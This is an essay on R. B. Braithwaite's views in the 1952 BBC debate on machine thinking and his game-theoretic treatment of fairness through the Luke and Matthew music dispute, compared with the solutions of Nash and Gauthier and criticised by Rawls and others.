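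Braithwaite saw the difficulty in vague analogies, where a person feels that two cases are alike but cannot say how. He said a machine could not recognise similarities unless its program specified which ones to expect. Turing disagreed, giving the example of someone who cannot understand a double negative until a friend compares it to crossing the road twice. He suggested that the brain may save parts by using the same ones to store two sets of ideas with the same logical pattern. The example is a poor reply to Braithwaite, since anyone can state exactly what double negation and crossing the road twice have in common. The suggested mechanism is a better reply, because it would let a brain or a machine connect two cases without a list of similarities to look for. Programs that learn from examples now routinely pick up similarities that no programmer specified, so Turing was right on this point,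 and Braithwaite's objection fails as a claim about what machines can do.

Braithwaite asked how a machine would really do it, and Turing admitted that he had left a great deal to the imagination. Newman then compared a computer's work to a mosaic, in which simple stones make up a complex picture. Braithwaite asked how many stones there were, and whether the brain had enough cells to work like a computer. He raised the possible objection that a computer that did everything a brain does might need more digits than a brain has room for, in which case the brain could not be working like a computer.

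Going by the speakers' numbers, this does not seem to have been a serious problem. Turing put the existing machine at half a million digits and treated each digit as equivalent to one nerve cell. Jefferson said that the brain had between 10,000 million and 15,000 million cells, at least 20,000 times as many. In his 1951 radio talk, Turing had guessed that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times the size of the Manchester computer, or 50 million digits. Even by Jefferson's lower figure, a brain would have 200 times that capacity. But Turing's figure was only a guess at the minimum, so it could not settle the question.

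### Emotions and the limits of the question

Jefferson argued that emotion makes humans quite different from machines. Upset people become confused, and hunger, fatigue and sexual urges all affect how they think. Braithwaite was not sure he agreed. He repeated that a machine would need appetites to learn from experience. Many psychologists, he said, held that emotions are by-products of appetites and have the biological function of bringing in higher levels of mental activity when the lower ones cannot cope. For example, people feel afraid of a danger when they have to think about it, but not when they can avoid it more or less automatically.

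A machine capable of learning in general might therefore need an "emotional apparatus", which would switch control to a different part of the machine when the surroundings differed by more than a certain amount from what would satisfy its appetites. Suppose a machine normally goes to the nearest socket when its battery runs down. If something blocks the socket and the charge falls below a set level, the apparatus stops this routine and starts a slower program that works out another route. On Braithwaite's account, this switch would do the job that fear does in a person, though he did not claim that the machine would feel anything. He added, partly as a joke, that a machine in a very hostile environment might need to be able to "go to bed with a neurosis", much as an electrical machine has a fuse.

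Turing said he did not envisage teaching a machine to throw temperamental scenes. He expected something of the kind to appear as a by-product of teaching, and thought people would be more interested in curbing it. Braithwaite, by contrast, thought a machine might need an emotional apparatus before it could learn in general. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of her biography of her son, Sara Turing remembered him facing his "opponents'" objections with some mild support from Newman. If she counted Braithwaite as an opponent, she was only partly right. He doubted that machines could recognise vague analogies, but he did not accept Jefferson's view that emotion sets humans apart from machines.

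Later Braithwaite tried to narrow the question to whether machines could do everything properly called thinking, rather than everything a man can do. Appreciating a picture, he said, involves both thinking and feeling, and only the thinking was relevant. To think, a machine had only to solve, or make a good attempt at solving, all the intellectual problems that its environment might present. He included rain, earthquakes and awkward questions from Turing in this environment. The machine would not need a sense of duty, a will, or temptations to resist.

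This is the closest Braithwaite came to a definition, and it differs from Turing's test in two ways. The machine would not have to pretend to be human, but it would have to deal with more than conversation. For example, a machine that answered every question well but did nothing sensible in an earthquake might pass Turing's test and fail Braithwaite's.

Newman pointed out that Braithwaite had said earlier that a machine could not learn to adjust to its environment without appetites, and now seemed to be leaving them out. Braithwaite agreed that a machine might need appetites in order to learn, and that learning is an essential part of thinking, but he said that the problems raised by a machine with appetites were not their concern that day. His position is consistent, since something can be necessary for thinking without being part of it, as a working heart is for a mathematician. But it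 leaves a large gap, because if machines cannot think without appetites, whether they can think depends partly on whether engineers can build appetites into them, and Braithwaite had set that question aside.

He then returned to his role as chair and asked whether a machine could make up new concepts. Newman preferred to ask where the doubtful territory begins, so Braithwaite asked for his answer to that. Newman said everyone would agree that a machine had begun to think if it could imitate the way a mathematician suddenly hits on an idea that solves a problem with no known method. Braithwaite asked no further questions in the script. He did not sum up or say whether machines could think, and Jefferson spoke last.

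### Whether he warned of danger

Braithwaite did not warn of any danger from machines, and the only threats he mentioned were to the machine itself, from a hostile environment or too much electric power. Other speakers on the same network had already warned of such dangers. In his talk of May 1951 Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He called this a new danger, remote but probably less than a thousand years away if it came at all. Two weeks earlier the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned that cheap machines could enrich a few factory owners and leave their former workers without jobs. Jones knows of no other BBC speaker of the period who recognised that computers might raise social issues.

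Braithwaite's silence about danger is weak evidence that he saw none, because the discussion was about whether machines could think, not what would happen if they did. According to Jones, none of the four speakers took part in another BBC broadcast about computers. After *Scientific Explanation* appeared, the BBC had Braithwaite discuss the philosophy of science with Stephen Toulmin, who had also just published a book on it. In June 1956 the BBC (1956) scheduled a two-part version of his lecture on religious belief.

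### Gödel and the Language Research Unit

In 1962 Braithwaite wrote a long introduction to an English translation of Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on undecidable propositions. Gödel had proved that in any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted. Some people argue from this that machines cannot think, because they believe every machine has such limits and the human mind does not. Turing had replied to a version of this argument in his 1950 article, but nobody raised it in the radio discussion. Braithwaite's introduction is a guide to the proof, so it gives little indication of whether he had changed his mind about machines.

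Braithwaite was also connected with computing through the philosopher Margaret Masterman, whom he had married in 1932. In the mid-1950s she founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit, an early centre for machine translation research. One of its methods used a thesaurus to help a machine choose between the senses of a word. For example, a thesaurus lists "plant" under both vegetation and industry, and if "soil" appears in the same sentence, the machine can choose vegetation. The thesaurus gives the machine groups of similar words in advance, which is the kind of help Braithwaite had said on the radio that a machine would need. This similarity does not show that the idea came from him, and the unit's research was the work of Masterman and her colleagues.

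## Game theory as a tool for moral philosophy

Braithwaite had set out his own view of ethics before the broadcast, in "Moral Principles and Inductive Policies", his 1950 lecture to the British Academy. He modelled this view on his defence of induction. Scientists justify accepting a particular hypothesis by pointing to an inductive policy, and according to Achinstein, Braithwaite thought people could justify particular acts in a similar way. Someone who returns a borrowed book can point to the policy of keeping promises, and that policy is justified by the ends it serves.

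On this view, people should follow a policy rather than ask whether each act serves their ends. Suppose the lender has forgotten about the book and the borrower still needs it. Keeping it might do more good than returning it, but the policy requires the borrower to return it. A critic could ask why the borrower should not adopt a better policy that makes an exception for forgotten books. The natural answer is that people could no longer rely on promises if everyone added such exceptions. That is a good reason to keep the policy simple, though it would not convince a borrower who was sure that nobody would find out.

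Braithwaite used the idea of a policy again in his lecture on religion, *An Empiricist's View of the Nature of Religious Belief*, which he gave on 22 November 1955. Some empiricists had argued that religious statements are meaningless because no observation could verify them. Braithwaite replied with an idea from Wittgenstein's later work, that the meaning of a statement lies in its use. Although nobody can verify by observation that God is love, an empiricist can investigate how Christians use the sentence. Braithwaite thought they use it to declare a policy of living a life of love, inwardly as well as in their behaviour. His account gives religious statements a meaning that an empiricist can accept, but many believers would reject it, because people who say that God is love usually mean to make a claim about God. Braithwaite kept that claim only as a story, which believers need not think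 true.

### Luke and Matthew

Justifying a policy by its ends works best when people share those ends. Most people who rely on induction share the aim of predicting correctly, but in moral disputes a policy that suits one person may frustrate another. Braithwaite took up a dispute of this kind in his inaugural lecture as Knightbridge Professor, on 2 December 1954. In the published version, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) responded to the common complaint that moral philosophers' theories have little bearing on everyday practical problems.

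Braithwaite's example was a quarrel between Luke and Matthew, bachelors in adjoining flats who can hear each other and both want to play music in the evening. Luke plays classical music on the piano, and Matthew plays jazz on the trumpet. Braithwaite wanted to advise them on how to divide the evenings fairly.

Braithwaite measured their preferences by Ramsey's method, which uses choices between gambles. Luke most prefers playing alone, which has a utility of 1, and least prefers cacophony, when both men play, which has a utility of 0. He is indifferent between listening to Matthew and tossing a coin to decide between these two outcomes, so listening to Matthew has a utility of 1/2. He thinks silence is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-six chance of playing alone and a five-in-six chance of cacophony, so silence has a utility of 1/6. Matthew's scale runs from 0 for silence to 1 for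 playing alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, Braithwaite gave only ratios between utilities, and R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa turned them into the following numbers in *Games and Decisions* (1957).

| | Matthew plays | Matthew does not play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luke plays | Luke 0, Matthew 1/9 | Luke 1, Matthew 2/9 |
| Luke does not play | Luke 1/2, Matthew 1 | Luke 1/6, Matthew 0 |

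Both men would rather listen to the other than put up with cacophony, so both gain if they agree that only one of them plays each evening. The table does not show how to divide the evenings, because each man's utilities are measured on a separate scale. Doubling all of Luke's utilities would describe the same preferences, so the two 1s do not mean that Luke enjoys playing alone as much as Matthew does.

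This is the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility, which had troubled welfare economists for about two decades. In 1953 Raiffa had proposed a way to arbitrate such disputes, but his method needed a common scale for the two parties. Braithwaite's main addition was a way to construct that scale.

### A common unit

Braithwaite started with what each man could secure without the other's help, using the maximin rule that he had also used to choose between statistical hypotheses. If Luke plays with probability *p*, he can expect (1 − *p*)/2 on evenings when Matthew plays and *p* + (1 − *p*)/6 when Matthew does not. The lower of these is highest when the two are equal, at *p* = 1/4. If Luke drew a card every evening and played only when it was a heart, he would average 3/8 whatever Matthew did. By the same calculation, Matthew should play with probability 1/5, which guarantees him an average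 of 1/5. Braithwaite called these strategies prudential.

Each man also has a counter-prudential strategy, which minimises the best average result the other can get. If Luke plays with probability 9/10, Matthew cannot average more than 1/5. If Matthew plays with probability 5/8, Luke cannot average more than 3/8.

If Luke switches from his prudential strategy to his counter-prudential one while Matthew stays prudential, Luke's expected utility rises from 3/8 to 223/300, a gain of 221/600. If Matthew makes the corresponding switch while Luke stays prudential, Matthew gains 221/720. Braithwaite proposed to treat these gains as equal, which means multiplying Luke's utilities by 5 and Matthew's by 6.

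Once both men's utilities are on one scale, subtracting Matthew's from Luke's shows who is ahead. If they cannot agree, Luke tries to maximize this difference and Matthew tries to minimize it.

| Luke's advantage over Matthew | Matthew plays | Matthew does not play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luke plays | −2/3 | 11/3 |
| Luke does not play | −7/2 | 5/6 |

Luke and Matthew each do better by playing, whatever the other does. The contest therefore ends with both playing at once and Matthew ahead by 2/3.

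Braithwaite then recommended the best agreement that keeps Matthew ahead by the same amount. Suppose Luke plays alone on a fraction *t* of the evenings and Matthew on the rest. Compared with cacophony, and on the original scales, Luke gains (1 + *t*)/2 and Matthew gains (8 − 7*t*)/9. Matthew's lead stays the same if the two gains are equal in the common unit:

5(1 + *t*)/2 = 6(8 − 7*t*)/9.

This gives *t* = 17/43, so Luke should have 17 of every 43 evenings and Matthew the other 26. In the lecture Braithwaite reached his solution by geometry, using an analogy between the situation and a parabola, and gave the algebra for the general case in an appendix.

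### Why Matthew gets more evenings

Matthew gets more because a failure to agree hurts him less. Cacophony is the worst result for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) calls this Matthew's threat advantage. It is large enough to decide which of them gets more evenings. If the men fell back on their prudential strategies when they failed to agree, equal gains in the same common unit would give Luke about 25 evenings in 43.

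The mathematician John Nash had given such problems a general form in 1950. In a bargaining problem, two parties must agree on one of the outcomes they could reach together. What each gets if they fail to agree is called the disagreement point, which here is cacophony. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two gains. The philosopher David Gauthier later preferred to compare each person's gain with the largest gain that person could have had.

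| Solution | What it does with the gains over cacophony | Luke's share of the evenings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | Maximises their product | 1/14 |
| Gauthier | Makes them equal as fractions of each man's largest possible gain | 4/11 |
| Braithwaite | Makes them equal in his common unit | 17/43 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the shares in Gauthier's solution as 4/14 and 7/14. This must be a misprint, because these shares do not add up to 1 and the payoffs give 4/11 and 7/11.

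Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains, gives Luke only about three evenings in 43. If Matthew played every evening, Luke would still get half of his largest possible gain from listening. Giving Luke a few evenings raises his gain by a slightly larger proportion than it reduces Matthew's, but beyond 1/14 of the evenings this is no longer true and the product falls.

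No solution has every desirable property. Nash's gives the same division however one scales the utilities, but a person can end up worse off under it when new and more favourable outcomes become possible. The proportional solution, which makes the gains equal after multiplying them by fixed weights, avoids this problem, but its division depends on the weights. Braithwaite's solution is of this type. Without its multipliers of 5 and 6, Luke would get 7/23 of the evenings, about 30 per cent instead of 40, so the case for Braithwaite's division depends heavily on whether the common unit is reasonable.

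### Objections to the unit and to the threats

The philosopher Patrick Suppes admired the lecture but thought Braithwaite had not justified the unit. Braithwaite's defence of it was almost entirely geometrical and mostly about symmetry, and Suppes doubted that two quarrelling musicians would accept an arbitrator's advice for such reasons. He wanted to derive the unit from simple principles that did not already assume it.

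Another possible reason for doubt is that the unit depends on an outcome neither man would ever choose. Suppose Luke liked silence a little more, giving it a utility of 1/4 instead of 1/6. Braithwaite's multipliers would then be 8 and 9, and Luke's share would fall from 17/43 to 4/11. The men would still never agree on silence, and failure to agree would still lead to cacophony. Luke could reasonably ask why he should lose evenings because he minds silence less. Nash's and Gauthier's solutions would not change.

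Braithwaite also probably did not compare how much the two men care. If everything about these evenings mattered ten times as much to Luke, he would still make the same choices between gambles, and Braithwaite would still give him 17 evenings. The unit seems more like one possible rule for settling the dispute than a measurement of who gains more.

John Rawls objected to the role of threats. In a footnote to *Justice as Fairness* (1958), he said the evenings were divided 26 to 17 because Matthew prefers cacophony to silence while Luke prefers silence. "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness," he wrote. He then supposed that Matthew played the drums and did not care whether Luke played, while Luke played violin sonatas. Matthew could get everything he wanted by drumming every evening, so on Braithwaite's analysis it would be fair for him to drum as often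 as he liked.

The drummer is also a problem for Nash's and Gauthier's solutions if they use the same disagreement point. Any solution that gives Matthew at least what he would get without an agreement has to let him drum every evening. Rawls thought the mistake was to start from a particular dispute and accept the parties' preferences and positions as given. He wanted people to agree on principles before they knew which disputes would arise, so that nobody could tailor the principles to their own case. He did not object to Braithwaite's mathematics, or to game theory as an account of how rational egoists might behave.

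In some disputes an arbitrator has to take threats seriously because otherwise the stronger party will walk away, but this does not justify Braithwaite's split of 17 evenings to 26. Both men prefer any division of the evenings to cacophony, even one in which Luke plays every time. Matthew would therefore lose by walking away from an equal split, so an arbitrator could recommend one. Rawls's objection seems right if Braithwaite wanted to explain what fairness is.

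Brian Barry, a political philosopher, argued in 1979 that Braithwaite and those who proposed other solutions had all made the mistake of dividing utility instead of opportunity. One simple way to divide opportunity would be to give each man the right to play undisturbed on half the evenings. Matthew would then get no extra evenings for his tolerance of noise. This division would ignore how much each man wants to play, which may seem wasteful if one of them hardly cares, but that man could give some of his evenings away. That seems fairer than taking them from him because he is easily disturbed.

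Other philosophers found the calculation absurd. Suppes described the case to one, who laughed. Suppes replied that nobody uses mechanics to decide how fast to drive on an icy road either, although a textbook might set it as a problem, and that a dispute between a union and a company would have seemed less silly. This defends the example well, but it does not justify the precision. Few people could say whether silence is worth 1/6 or 1/4 to them, and with Braithwaite's method the difference changes Luke's share by more than one evening in 43.

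### The forecast for moral philosophy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem in ethics. He thought it might change ethics as deeply as statistics had changed the social sciences. This has not happened, although some moral and political philosophers now use it a good deal.

It took a long time for anyone to build a whole moral theory on game theory. In the volume of essays that Mellor edited in Braithwaite's honour in 1980, only two of the twelve titles were about game theory or fairness. Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, arguably the first systematic theory of this kind, came out in 1986, 32 years after Braithwaite's lecture. Gauthier asked what principles rational people would agree on, and why they should keep to them when they could gain by cheating. He answered that people do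 better if they are disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, as long as they can recognise each other. Critics doubt both that people can reliably recognise each other's dispositions and that it is rational to keep an agreement once they could gain by breaking it.

Ken Binmore followed with *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (two volumes, 1994 and 1998). He combined bargaining theory with evolutionary game theory, which studies how patterns of behaviour spread through a population. Like Braithwaite, Binmore and Gauthier analysed fairness as a bargaining problem, but neither adopted Braithwaite's common unit. Nash's bargaining solution remains the most widely used among game theorists, and probably among philosophers too. More recently, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Moehler have used bargaining theory to ask how people with deeply different values could find rules for living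 together.

Brian Skyrms used game theory for a different purpose, to explain how a habit of equal division might arise. In his model, people meet in pairs at random and each claims a third, a half or two-thirds of some good. They get what they claim if the two claims add up to no more than the whole, and nothing otherwise. Strategies that do well become more common. In about 62 per cent of 10,000 runs from random starting points, everyone ended up claiming half. This may help to explain why equal division seems natural to people, but it gives an arbitrator no reason to recommend equal division.

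Braithwaite's forecast therefore came true mainly among philosophers who think of morality as a kind of agreement. Even among them, game theory has not produced a single answer to his problem. They have used it to work out what each solution implies, but they still need moral arguments to choose between solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy predicts that game theory's greatest future influence will come from work on practical problems such as climate change, taxation and the management of shared resources.
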